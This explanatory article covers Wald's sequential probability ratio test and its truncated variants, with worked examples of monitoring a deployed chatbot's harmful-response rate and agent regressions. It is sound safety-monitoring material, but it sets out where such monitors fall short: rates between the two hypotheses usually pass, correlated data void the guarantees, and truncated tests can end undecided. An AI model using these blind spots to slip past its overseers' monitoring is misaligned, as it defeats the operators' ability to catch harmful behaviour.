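# Sequential probability ratio tests for monitoring model behaviour: Wald's test, its truncated variants and their guarantees

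## What a monitor has to decide, and why repeated checking breaks an ordinary test

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical method for choosing between two hypotheses while data are still coming in. After each observation, the user either stops and chooses a hypothesis or takes another observation, so the sample size is not fixed in advance. Abraham Wald developed the method at Columbia University during the Second World War for industrial quality control. Researchers now use it, and methods derived from it, to monitor language models (the programs behind chatbots) and agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps using software tools.

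The operator of a deployed model wants to know whether too many of its responses are harmful, much as a factory inspector wants to know whether too many items in a batch are defective. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a method for estimating the probability that a model produces a harmful output, to guide deployment decisions. Once the model is in use, its responses arrive in a stream, and at any moment the operator can raise an alarm, declare the rate of harmful responses acceptable or keep watching.

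### Two rates in place of one threshold

A chatbot's operator might have a human or automatic reviewer mark every response as harmful or harmless. The operator might consider it acceptable for 1% of responses to be harmful, but not 3%.

Statisticians test two rates against each other: an acceptable rate p₀ = 1% (the null hypothesis) and an unacceptable rate p₁ = 3% (the alternative). If the true rate lies between them, the operator tolerates either verdict. With a single threshold of, say, 2%, no sample of practical size could establish whether the true rate exceeded it if the two were close. Telling 1.9% from 2.1%, with the error rates chosen below, would take about 42,000 responses. The operator chooses the gap between p₀ and p₁, but a narrow gap requires many more responses, because the sample size grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap.

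A false alarm, or type I error, occurs when the operator declares the rate too high although it is acceptable. A miss, or type II error, occurs when the operator declares the rate acceptable although it is too high. The example allows a false-alarm probability α of 5% and a miss probability β of 10%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) notes that false alarms interrupt users unnecessarily and misses give the operator a false sense of security. A rule that counts harmful responses only needs to control the errors at the two chosen rates, because false alarms become rarer below 1% and misses become rarer above 3%.

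The 5% is the chance of an alarm on a model whose rate is acceptable. It is easy to misread as the share of alarms that are false, which can be much higher. Suppose an operator audits 100 models, 95 with a rate of 1% and five with a rate of 3%. A test with these error rates would raise four or five false alarms and four or five true ones.

### Likelihood, independence and a moving rate

The likelihood of a rate is the probability that it assigns to the data actually observed. For n responses in a given order, k of them harmful, that probability is

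pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Wald built his test on the likelihood ratio, which here is the likelihood at a 3% rate of harmful responses divided by the likelihood at 1%. Eight harmful responses among 390 give a ratio of about 2.7, which favours the higher rate. Seven give about 0.88, which slightly favours the lower one.

The formula assumes that the labels are independent, meaning that earlier labels carry no information about the next one. An operator can come close to this by drawing responses at random from many unrelated conversations. Taking responses in order of arrival can introduce autocorrelation, a correlation between observations near each other in time. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes an example. From 5 August 2025, a bug sent about 0.8% of requests for the company's Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so if a user's request went to a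 wrong server, their follow-up requests probably would too. Anyone labelling each request as misrouted or not would have seen the faults in clusters.

The same bug produced non-stationary data, which is data whose distribution changes over time. A change in load balancing on 29 August increased the affected traffic, which peaked two days later at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to the timeline in *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Because the affected share changed during the month, no single value of p describes the whole month.

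The conditional rate, which is the probability that the next response is harmful given everything observed so far, covers both complications. *Near-Optimal, Near-Calibrated, Non-Parametric Sequential Tests and Confidence Sequences with Possibly Dependent Observations* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lindon, 2022) sets up the sequential testing problem using the conditional mean, which is the same as the conditional rate when harmful responses are coded as 1 and others as 0. A user who has just found a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards is likely to send it again, so the conditional rate in that conversation might jump to 50% while the average over all conversations stays at 1%. If responses are independent and the rate is constant, the conditional rate equals p at every step. The calculations that follow assume this, but correlation can make the true error rates very different from the stated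 ones.

### The test with a fixed sample

In the ordinary version of the test, the operator settles two numbers in advance: how many responses to collect, n, and how many harmful ones among them trigger an alarm, c. A standard formula based on the normal (bell-shaped) distribution gives a first estimate of n:

n = [ (z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]²

Here z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 1.282 are the points that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 5% and 10%. The numerator is 0.382 and the denominator is 0.02, so n is about 366.

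A sample of 366 responses is slightly too small. At a rate of 1%, the expected count of harmful responses is below four, and the distribution of such small counts is lopsided, unlike a bell curve. With 366 responses, an alarm at seven harmful ones has a false-alarm probability of about 7.7%, and an alarm at eight has a miss probability of about 14%, so neither threshold meets both targets. The smallest adequate sample, calculated from exact binomial probabilities, is 390 responses with an alarm at eight or more harmful ones. The false-alarm probability is then about 4.5% and the miss probability just under 10%. At a true rate of 2%, in the middle of the tolerated interval, the alarm goes off about 52% of the time.

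A fixed-sample test can be expensive when each observation is an agent run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) is a framework for testing whether an agent has got worse after a change. It puts the fixed sample at about 100 runs per scenario for detecting a ten-point fall in the success rate, with the same 5% and 10% error targets. A suite of 50 scenarios then takes 5,000 runs. At $5 to $15 for each complex run on a leading model, one check costs $25,000 to $75,000.

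Delay also matters. If the chatbot's harmful rate were 20%, the eighth harmful response would arrive after about 40 responses on average. The operator could raise the alarm then without changing either error rate, because the remaining 350 responses can't lower the count. Checking the count after every response is harmless here because the alarm threshold stays at eight throughout.

### Repeating the test as the data grow

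An impatient operator might instead run a 5% test after every response. Each time, the operator computes the p-value, the probability of seeing at least the observed number of harmful responses if the true rate is 1%, and raises the alarm as soon as it falls to 5% or less. One harmful response among the first five is enough to raise the alarm, as are two among the first 35, three among the first 82 or four among the first 137. The required number keeps rising until it reaches eight.

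Each of these tests has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%. But on a model whose true rate is exactly 1%, the probability that at least one of them has raised a false alarm is about 5% by the fifth response, 11% by the 82nd and 17% by the 390th, compared with 4.5% for the single test on the same 390 responses. The difference comes from streams that look bad early but unremarkable later. The single test at the end raises no alarm on these streams, but an operator who tests throughout will already have stopped at the early cluster.

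In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how fast the false positive rate rises with repeated testing for several kinds of data. For normally distributed observations, testing five times raises a nominal 5% rate to about 14%, and testing ten times raises it to about 19%. In *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978), Pocock gave such figures for cancer researchers, along with the stricter significance level each test would need to bring the overall rate back to 5%.

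| Equally spaced tests on the growing data | Chance of at least one false alarm at 5% per test | Level per test that gives 5% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.06% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Ten tests on ten separate batches of data would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance is lower for ten looks at one growing data set, because successive looks share most of their observations and so their errors largely coincide.

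Later calculations with different data agree closely. *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014), a post on the blog Statistics in Seattle, re-created the 1969 table for yes-or-no data by simulating 10,000 streams of fair coin tosses and testing after each toss. By 150 tosses, 26% of the streams had produced a false alarm. Miller, in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, gives a false-alarm rate of 26.1% for web experiments tested after every observation, and mentions that at least one software package stops experiments automatically in this way. With 100 looks, Pocock's table gives 37%, and Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, found 37.6% in a simulated comparison of two groups.

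If an ordinary test is repeated as data accumulate, the probability of a false alarm eventually approaches certainty. Let Z be the number of harmful responses in excess of expectation, divided by its standard deviation. In large samples, the ordinary test raises an alarm whenever Z passes 1.645. Under the acceptable rate, Z stays around zero, but by the law of the iterated logarithm its highest peaks grow in proportion to √(2 log log n), where n is the number of responses, so they eventually exceed any fixed threshold. Bibaut and colleagues point out that an analyst who wants to reject a true hypothesis can therefore do so by continuing to collect data. The peaks grow extremely slowly, however. Most of the practical damage happens in the first ten or twenty looks, and Pocock's figure for the probability of a false alarm within 1,000 looks is still only 53%.

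A more cautious stopping rule doesn't solve the problem either. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, examines users who stop only if the p-value is below 5% and a sample-size calculator, given the effect seen so far, shows that they already have enough data. By 10,000 observations, their false-alarm rate is still more than double the nominal rate, because the chance fluctuation that lowers the p-value also inflates the effect entered into the calculator.

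The stricter significance levels in the table work for a planned series of looks. Pocock illustrates them with a trial of two drug combinations against lymphoma, which he treats as if the investigators had planned five analyses. At the fifth, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference is significant at 5% in an ordinary test but does not reach the 1.58% level that five looks require, and Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive. To use this correction, investigators must decide the number of looks before the data arrive. Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, made the same point to doctors in a two-page note in 1974, as Gluud and Thorlund (2025) recount in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data*. Few investigators were planning this way. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials,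 33 had analysed their results while the trial was running, and 22 of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules had none.

### Three monitoring problems

Whether an operator can plan the looks depends on what the monitoring is for. In the chatbot example, the operator needs one verdict on a fixed rate. The model stays the same during the test, each response counts as one observation, and the test ends when the operator accepts or rejects the model. Testing an agent after a change to its prompt or tools has the same form. Bhardwaj's framework adds a third outcome, "inconclusive", for cases where the runs so far are not enough to decide.

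Judging a single model run is a different task, because the observations are the steps of that run and the operator wants to stop a failing run before it wastes money or does harm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) works with verifiers, models that score each step an agent takes. These scores depend on one another in complicated ways, nobody knows beforehand how many steps the run will have, and checking after every step makes false alarms more likely. The false-alarm rate here is the share of successful runs that the monitor flags.

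The remaining task is to monitor the model for as long as it is deployed. Bhardwaj describes an agent that routes 93% of customer-support tickets correctly on Monday and 71% by Wednesday, because the provider has updated the underlying model without telling anyone. A team that tests only after its own changes would have had no reason to test that Wednesday. Continuous monitoring might catch the drop, but it has to continue even after a verdict of "acceptable" on Monday, and Pocock's correction requires a final number of looks, which open-ended monitoring doesn't have.

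## Wald's sequential probability ratio test, 1943 to 1948

Wald's test lets an analyst look at the data after every observation without fixing the number of looks in advance. It grew out of a US Navy comparison of two projectile designs, which were fired in pairs to record which did better each time. Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, quotes Friedman's account of the standard advice, which was to fire, say, 1,000 pairs and call one design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this wasted ammunition, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often know the answer after a few hundred rounds.

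Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis heard this complaint at the Statistical Research Group, a wartime team at Columbia University. Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz formed the core of the group in 1942, according to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*. Wallis and Friedman suspected that a test designed to stop early could save enough observations to outweigh its loss of efficiency, but they doubted they could work out the mathematics, so they took the idea to Wald. In Wallis's recollection, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wald was unenthusiastic at the first meeting. He phoned the next day to say that such tests might exist but would probably be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he phoned again to say that they did exist, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

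Factory inspectors already used plans that called for a second sample if the first was inconclusive, and Walter Bartky extended these to many stages in 1943. Wald set out a more general theory in a report to the government in September 1943 and published it in June 1945 in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945).

### The algorithm

The operator of the chatbot keeps track of one number, the likelihood ratio λ, which starts at 1. Each harmful response multiplies it by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each harmless one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After every response, the operator compares λ with an upper boundary B and a lower boundary A:

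- If λ ≥ B, stop and raise the alarm.
- If λ ≤ A, stop and accept the model.
- Otherwise, review another response.

For a false-alarm target α and a miss target β, Wald's boundaries are

B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α).

With targets of 5% and 10%, B is 18 and A is about 0.105. The same boundaries apply to any other pair of rates, because p₀ and p₁ affect only the size of the steps.

Taking the logarithm of λ makes the calculation easier by turning multiplication into addition. A harmful response adds 1.099, a harmless one subtracts 0.0204, and the test continues while the total lies between −2.25 and 2.89. If the first 111 responses are all harmless, the test ends with an acceptance. Each harmful response postpones acceptance by about 55 responses, counting itself and the 54 or so harmless ones needed to cancel it.

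The whole test fits in a table of counts that a reviewer could use without computing a logarithm:

| Harmful responses so far | Raise the alarm if they came within the first | Accept if there are no more by response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 111 |
| 1 | – | 166 |
| 2 | – | 220 |
| 3 | 22 | 275 |
| 4 | 77 | 330 |
| 5 | 132 | 385 |

An operator who repeats a 5% test after every response may raise the alarm after a single harmful response. Wald's test requires at least three harmful responses, and three are enough only if they all occur within the first 22 responses.

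### Why these boundaries work

Consider any stream of responses that ends in an alarm. Since λ is at least B at that point, this exact stream is at least B times as probable at a rate of 3% as at 1%. The same is true of every other stream that ends in an alarm, so it is true of their total probability. Write α′ and β′ for the test's true error probabilities, as distinct from the targets. The total probability of an alarm is 1 − β′ at the 3% rate and α′ at the 1% rate, so

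1 − β′ ≥ Bα′.

Streams that end in acceptance give the matching inequality,

β′ ≤ A(1 − α′).

The totals include streams of every length, so they already account for testing after each response. False alarms therefore do not accumulate as they do when an operator repeats an ordinary test.

The argument assumes that the test always ends. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves this by finding a run of observations long enough to cross the whole gap between the boundaries. In the example, five harmful responses in a row are enough, because they add 5.49 to the logarithm and the gap is 5.14. Each new block of five responses has the same small chance of being such a run. The probability that the test is still running therefore shrinks at least geometrically towards zero, although there is no upper limit on the number of responses it may need.

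If λ always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities. Setting α′ = α and β′ = β and solving for B and A then gives Wald's formulas.

### Overshoot

In practice, λ usually passes a boundary instead of landing on it, and the excess is the overshoot. The equalities are then only approximate, but the inequalities still hold. With Wald's boundaries they give

α′ ≤ 1/B = α/(1 − β) and β′ ≤ A = β/(1 − α).

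In the example, the false-alarm probability can't exceed 5.6% and the miss probability can't exceed 10.5%. Multiplying out the two inequalities and adding them shows that α′ + β′ ≤ α + β, so at most one of the error probabilities can be above its target.

The test can overshoot the upper boundary much further than the lower one. A harmless response lowers λ by only 2%, so the test ends almost exactly on the lower boundary. A harmful response triples λ, and can take it from just under the upper boundary of 18 to nearly 54. That is much stronger evidence than the operator asked for, so false alarms are rarer than the target rate.

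An exact calculation, which extends the table of counts beyond five harmful responses, gives a true false-alarm probability of about 3.5% and a true miss probability of about 10.05%, slightly above the 10% target. TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* states that the true errors are typically smaller than the targets. The excess here has no practical importance, but an operator who has promised a regulator a miss rate of "at most 10%" could not strictly claim to have met it.

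Boundaries of 1/α = 20 and β = 0.1 would guarantee both targets and lengthen the test by only a few responses on average. An operator who wants faster alarms could lower the upper boundary to about 12.5, which would raise the true false-alarm rate to roughly the 5% allowed. The boundary needed depends on the two rates, so the operator has to recalculate it for each design.

### How long the test takes

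The average length follows from a result known as Wald's identity. Let Z be the amount that one response adds to the logarithm of λ, S the total when the test stops, and N the number of responses reviewed. Then

E[S] = E[N] × E[Z],

where E means the average over repeated tests. The identity would be obvious if N were fixed. It is less so when N depends on the data, because the last step of a test that ends in an alarm is always upward. The proof in *The sequential probability ratio test* counts each possible response separately. Whether the test gets as far as the tenth response depends only on the first nine, so the tenth response, if it is taken, has the same average step as any other. The average total is therefore E[Z] multiplied by the sum of the probabilities of reaching the first response, the second, and so on, and that sum is E[N].

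At a rate of 1%, the average step is

0.01 × 1.0986 − 0.99 × 0.0204 = −0.0092.

Ignoring overshoot, S ends at −2.25 in the 95% of tests that accept and at 2.89 in the 5% that raise the alarm, so its average final value is −1.994. Dividing this by the average step gives an average test length of about 216 responses. At 3%, the average final value is 0.9 × 2.89 − 0.1 × 2.25 = 2.376 and the average step is 0.0132, which gives about 181 responses.

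The fixed-sample test needed 390 responses, so these figures represent savings of 45% and 54%. Such savings are normal, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* mentions 50% or more in many cases. Overshoot reduces them somewhat because λ must move further than the calculation assumes, so the exact averages are about 225 and 207 responses.

Test lengths vary widely around these averages. On a model with a 1% rate, about a third of tests stop after exactly 111 responses, none of them harmful, and another fifth stop after 166 responses, one of them harmful. About one in ten runs past 390 responses. On a much worse model, with a 20% rate, the test raises the alarm after about 16 responses on average, compared with 40 for an operator who waits for the eighth harmful response.

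Apart from its sign, the average step is the relative entropy between the two hypotheses, a measure of how well one observation distinguishes them. *Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) gives an approximation for very strict error targets, in which the expected sample size is the distance to the correct boundary divided by the relative entropy. Since that distance is a logarithm, the expected sample size grows slowly as the targets tighten when the true rate is p₀ or p₁. Cutting the miss target from 10% to 1% moves the lower boundary from −2.25 to −4.55, which only about doubles the length of the test on a good model.

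### Verdicts at other true rates

A real model's rate will seldom be exactly 1% or 3%. Wald found a way to approximate the probability of each verdict at any constant rate p, which he described in a memorandum of April 1944 cited in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. It starts by finding a power h, other than zero, for which

p × 3ʰ + (1 − p) × (0.97/0.99)ʰ = 1.

With that choice, λʰ stays at 1 on average from one response to the next, and its average is still 1 when the test stops. Ignoring overshoot, λ is then either A or B. If Q is the probability of acceptance, this means that

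Q × Aʰ + (1 − Q) × Bʰ ≈ 1, so Q ≈ (Bʰ − 1)/(Bʰ − Aʰ).

At 1%, h is 1 and the formula returns the intended 95%. At 3%, h is −1 and it returns 10%. Once Q is known, Wald's identity gives the average length as before.

At a rate of about 1.82%, the upward and downward steps cancel on average, so the log ratio has no drift. Here h is zero and the formula becomes a ratio of distances. The upper boundary is 2.89 away and the lower one 2.25, so the test reaches the lower one first with probability 2.89/5.14, or 56%. Wald's identity can't give the expected length because both sides are zero, but the companion identity E[S²] = E[N] × E[Z²] can. The average of S² is 2.89 × 2.25 = 6.51 and the average of Z² is 0.0224, which gives an expected length of about 290 responses.

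| True rate | Chance of an alarm | Average number of responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 151 |
| 1% | 5% | 216 |
| 1.5% | 24% | 280 |
| 1.82% | 44% | 290 |
| 2% | 55% | 282 |
| 3% | 90% | 181 |
| 4% | 98% | 114 |

These figures are Wald's approximations, which ignore overshoot. With overshoot included, the driftless case gives closer to 41% alarms and 330 responses, because an upward jump usually carries the total past 2.89.

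Alarms become steadily rarer as the rate of harmful responses falls, and a simple proof shows, without approximation, that the bound of 5.6% on the chance of an alarm holds for every constant rate below 1%. Relabelling each harmful response from a model with a 1% rate as harmless with probability one half gives a stream with a rate of 0.5%. Its likelihood ratio is never higher than the original's, since every relabelling replaces a tripling with a small decrease. If the relabelled stream reaches the upper boundary before the lower one, the original must have done so too, at the same response or earlier, so the relabelled stream can't have a higher chance of an alarm. Other relabelling probabilities cover the other rates below 1%. Relabelling harmless responses as harmful extends the miss bound in the same way to every constant rate above 3%.

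### What the choice of p₁ does

A model that produces harmful responses at a rate of 1.5% exceeds the operator's acceptable rate of 1% by half, yet it passes the test about three times in four. This happens because the operator set p₁ at 3%, so the test compares 1% with 3%, and data from a 1.5% model usually fit 1% better. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the rate is below 1%.

The rate without drift is roughly the dividing line between models that tend to pass and models that tend to fail, and the operator can move it by changing p₁. If p₁ were 2%, the line would fall to 1.44%, and a model at 1.5% would raise the alarm about half the time. The test would also take longer, with an average of about 640 responses on a model at 1%. If p₁ were 5%, the average would be only about 81 responses, but the line would rise to 2.5%, and a model with twice the acceptable rate would pass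 72% of the time. All three designs have the same target error rates of 5% and 10%, so a reader can't tell from the error rates alone which of these tests a monitoring report describes.

### The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem

Wald conjectured early on that no other test could reach a decision with fewer observations on average, and Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved it in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*. The theorem applies to independent and identically distributed observations and two hypotheses that each specify the distribution completely. If an SPRT with A < 1 < B has true error probabilities α′ and β′, then any other test with a false-alarm probability of at most α′ and a miss probability of at most β′ has an expected sample size at least as large under both the null hypothesis and the alternative.

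Surprisingly, one test is best under both hypotheses. The theorem implies that tolerating slower alarms on bad models cannot speed up the acceptance of good ones, on average, unless one of the error probabilities increases.

The proof goes through a different problem, in which the operator starts with a probability π that the rate is 3% and puts a price on everything. Each response costs c to review, a false alarm costs w₀ and a miss costs w₁. Coleman treats this as a problem in dynamic programming, the method of finding the best action now by assuming the best actions later. The lowest achievable expected cost, J(π), satisfies

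J(π) = min{ πw₁, (1 − π)w₀, c + E[J(π′)] }.

The three terms are the expected costs of accepting now, raising the alarm now and reviewing another response, after which π becomes π′ by Bayes' rule. If π is close to 0 or 1, reviewing another response costs more than it is expected to save. The operator therefore continues only while π lies in some interval between 0 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds on the 3% rate are the starting odds multiplied by λ, so an interval for π is also an interval for λ, and the rule with the lowest expected cost is an SPRT.

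The proof then runs this in reverse. For any given SPRT, and any starting probability π strictly between 0 and 1, there are prices that make that SPRT the cheapest rule. A rival with no larger error probabilities pays no more for its mistakes. It can't be cheaper overall, so it must pay at least as much for its observations:

(1 − π)E₀[N] + πE₁[N]

is at least as large for the rival as for the SPRT, where E₀ and E₁ are the averages under the 1% and 3% rates. This holds for every π between 0 and 1. Letting π approach 0 leaves only the comparison at 1%, and letting it approach 1 leaves only the comparison at 3%.

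Wald and Wolfowitz's result has stood, but their published proof had gaps. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, points out that they had not properly shown that their optimal rule always stops, and that a later step needed an assumption they had not stated. Skibinsky repaired both gaps and removed the restrictions on which rival tests the theorem covers.

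The theorem compares the SPRT only with tests whose error probabilities are no higher than the SPRT's actual ones, which are 3.5% and 10.05% in the example. A test that uses the full 5% allowance for false alarms can therefore be faster, as the SPRT with its upper boundary at 12.5 is. The theorem also requires independent data with a constant distribution. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that the two boundary inequalities still hold for dependent observations, provided that λ is the ratio of the correct joint probabilities. The formulas for the average length do not hold in that case.

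### Between the two rates

The theorem covers the expected sample size only at p₀ and p₁. Between them, the SPRT can be slower than a fixed-sample test, and it is slowest near the rate without drift. In the running example, the SPRT needs 330 responses at that rate, including overshoot, which is still fewer than the fixed-sample test's 390.

Stricter error targets reverse the comparison at 1.82%. If the operator wants both error rates at 0.1%, the boundaries for the log ratio move out to ±6.91, and the average length at 1.82% is 6.91²/0.0224, or about 2,130 responses. A fixed sample needs only about 1,740 by the normal approximation. At 1% and 3%, the SPRT still needs far fewer responses than the fixed sample, averaging about 750 and 520 respectively.

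This is because a log ratio without drift reaches a boundary only through random fluctuation. Its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of responses, so doubling the distance to the boundaries quadruples the average length of the test. With drift, doubling the distance only doubles the average length. The fixed sample size also grows roughly in proportion to the boundary distance as the error targets become stricter, so at a driftless rate the fixed-sample test eventually needs fewer responses than the sequential test does on average.

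An operator can't rule this case out in advance, because a model whose rate lies between 1% and 3% is the kind of model that needs a test. Some tests also run longer than the average. With error rates of 0.1% and a true rate of 1.82%, about 7% of tests would still have no verdict after 5,000 responses.

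## Putting a limit on the number of observations

Wald's test ends with probability one if the responses are independent and the harmful rate is constant, but it has no maximum length. In the chatbot example, the chance that the test is still running falls by about 30% with every 55 further responses if the model's harmful rate is 1% or 3%, but by only about 19% if the rate is 2%. After 400 responses, 10% of tests are still undecided at a rate of 1%, 11% at 3% and 27% at 2%. At 2%, about 6% are still undecided after 800 responses.

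The assumptions also affect how long the test runs. Suppose the operator keeps replaying a fixed suite of 55 prompts, and the model always fails only the last one. Its failure rate is then 1.82%, very close to the rate at which the log ratio has no drift. Each pass through the suite lowers the log ratio by about 0.0035, so the test needs more than 18,000 responses to reach the lower boundary. A test with so little drift would normally end much sooner because of random fluctuation, but the results here repeat exactly on every pass.

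Novikov and Farkhshatov (2022), in *Design and performance evaluation in Kiefer-Weiss problems*, calculated how long Wald's test can run. In one of their examples, each observation is a set of three trials, and the test has to tell a success rate of 5% from one of 8%. With both error targets at 5%, a fixed-sample test needs 241 observations. At a success rate between the two, Wald's test averages 192, but one run in a hundred reaches about 748. With both targets at 0.1%, the fixed-sample test needs 847 observations, while Wald's test averages 1,053 and one run in a hundred reaches about 4,124.

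Few operators can promise unlimited reviewer time. Truncation means ending the test at a preset number of observations if no boundary has been crossed by then (the word has another meaning in the name "truncated mixture SPRT"). *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* covered truncation in 1945. In *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy*, BenZvi, Connolly and Westerhoff (2007) adapted Wald's derivation to the search for the sources of cosmic rays. Data are so scarce in that field that, until a few years before their paper, the published world data set at the highest energies held little more than 100 events.

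### Four rules for an undecided test

When the chatbot test reaches its limit without a verdict, the operator can do one of four things:

- Take the likelier hypothesis, which means raising the alarm if the likelihood ratio λ is above 1 and accepting the model otherwise. This can raise both error rates.
- Default to "acceptable". Misses become more common, while false alarms can only become rarer.
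- Default to alarm. False alarms become more common, while misses can only become rarer.
- Report no verdict. Neither error rate rises, but some tests now end without an answer.

The effect of the last option depends on what happens to the model after an undecided test. If the model stays in service, the operator has in practice accepted it, and the misses are the same as under a default to "acceptable". A monitoring report that uses this rule should therefore give the share of undecided tests along with the two error rates.

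BenZvi and colleagues used a stricter rule in their simulations, counting every test still undecided after 1,000 events as a false alarm to make sure that a design was usable. Their alternative hypothesis covers a range of rates instead of a single one, and if the range starts too close to the null rate, a large share of tests remains undecided. With a null rate of 10%, the range had to start at 14% before the design met its error target.

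Some sequential tests use boundaries that narrow until they meet, which forces a decision by that point. Wald's boundaries stay the same distance apart, so a truncated version needs a rule for choosing a hypothesis if the test statistic is still between them at the last observation.

### Wald's bounds

Suppose the operator takes the likelier hypothesis after m responses, and consider a false alarm from this truncated test. If the operator had let the test continue, it would have ended either in an alarm or in acceptance. The alarms are errors that the untruncated test makes too, and their probability is at most its false-alarm probability α′. The others are errors that truncation has added. They can occur only if λ lies between 1 and the upper boundary B after m responses. The same argument works for misses, so

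α(m) ≤ α′ + P₀(1 < λₘ < B) and β(m) ≤ β′ + P₁(A < λₘ ≤ 1),

where P₀ and P₁ are probabilities at rates of 1% and 3%. Each error rate grows by at most the probability of ending in the undecided zone on the wrong side of 1.

In the example, log λ after n responses, k of them harmful, is 1.119k − 0.0204n. At n = 400, λ is below the lower boundary if five or fewer responses were harmful and above the upper boundary if ten or more were. The test is still undecided if six to nine were harmful, and λ is above 1 for eight and nine.

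The Poisson distribution approximates the probability of each count well when the event is rare. At a rate of 1%, the expected number of harmful responses is μ = 4, and the probability of exactly k is e^(−μ)μᵏ/k!. The probability of eight or nine is therefore 3.0% + 1.3% = 4.3%. At a rate of 3%, μ is 12, and the probability of six or seven is 2.5% + 4.4% = 6.9%. Adding these to the 5% and 10% targets gives at most 9.3% false alarms and 16.9% misses.

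If the operator always gives the same verdict when the test reaches the limit undecided, the whole undecided zone counts towards one type of error. The probability of ending in this zone, with six to nine harmful responses, is about 22% at the 3% rate and 21% at the 1% rate. With a limit of 800 observations, this outcome is much less likely. The zone then runs from 13 to 17 harmful responses, and λ is above 1 from 15 upwards.

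| Rule for an undecided test | False alarms, limit 400 | Misses, limit 400 | False alarms, limit 800 | Misses, limit 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the likelier hypothesis | 9.3% | 16.9% | 6.6% | 11.4% |
| Default to "acceptable" | 5% | 32% | 5% | 18% |
| Default to alarm | 26% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Report no verdict | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |

All of these figures are approximate upper limits, because they use the target error rates of 5% and 10% for the untruncated test. A strict guarantee requires using 5.6% and 10.5% instead, which adds about half a percentage point to each figure.

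The true error rates are considerably lower, mainly because the bounds include some streams that should be excluded. A model at 1% has a 4.3% chance of producing eight or nine harmful responses among 400, but in about half of those cases the test has stopped before response 400. Some of the streams that are still undecided would have raised the alarm later anyway, and α′ already includes them. Overshoot also keeps the untruncated false-alarm rate below its target.

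### Calculating the exact error rates

A short recursion replaces the bounds with exact figures. Let f(n, k) be the probability that the test is still running after n responses with k of them harmful, for a true rate p. Before the first response, f(0, 0) = 1. Then, for each new response:

1. Calculate g(n, k) = (1 − p) × f(n − 1, k) + p × f(n − 1, k − 1) for every k. The count reaches k either by staying there or by rising from k − 1.
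2. If n and k put λ at or above the upper boundary, add g(n, k) to the total probability of an alarm and set f(n, k) to zero.
3. If they put λ at or below the lower boundary, add g(n, k) to the total probability of acceptance and set f(n, k) to zero.
4. Otherwise, set f(n, k) equal to g(n, k) and continue.

At the limit, the operator assigns the remaining probability according to the chosen rule. The recursion gives the false-alarm rate when run at p = 1% and the miss rate when run at p = 3%. The expected sample size is the sum of all the values f(n, k) before the limit. In the example, at most five values of k need tracking at any point, so the calculation fits in a spreadsheet.

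Novikov and Farkhshatov run the recursion backwards, starting at the limit and computing, for each combination of n and k, the probability that the test will end in acceptance. The error rates are the same, and an operator partway through a test can also see how likely each verdict is. Their code is public, and they also use it for untruncated tests by setting the limit so high that it has little effect.

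The three rules that always give a verdict turn out to be versions of a single rule, which is to raise the alarm if the count at the limit reaches some cut-off. With a limit of 400, the exact figures for each cut-off are:

| Alarm at response 400 if harmful responses number at least | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (default to alarm) | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| 7 | 8.8% | 10.1% |
| 8 (take the likelier hypothesis) | 5.3% | 12.6% |
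| 9 | 3.6% | 16.4% |
| 10 (default to "acceptable") | 3.1% | 19.8% |

No cut-off meets both error targets, although a fixed sample of 390 responses does. Early verdicts already account for some of the errors the sequential test is allowed, so it needs a higher limit than the fixed sample size to match the fixed sample's error rates. If the limit is 800 and the test chooses the more likely hypothesis when it gets there, false alarms stay below 4% and misses are about 10.2%, only slightly worse than with no limit.

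Truncation saves few observations on average. A limit of 400 shortens the test by fewer than 20 responses, whether the true rate is 1% or 3%. The main benefit of truncation is that the operator knows in advance the most responses the test can require.

### SPRT-z, a truncated test for online experiments

*Sequential Probability Ratio Test Using Z-Statistics (SPRT-Z)* (Ho and Thomas, 2026) describes a truncated test that the software company Atlassian uses to compare users who have a new feature with a control group who don't. An operator who splits traffic between two versions of a model makes the same kind of comparison.

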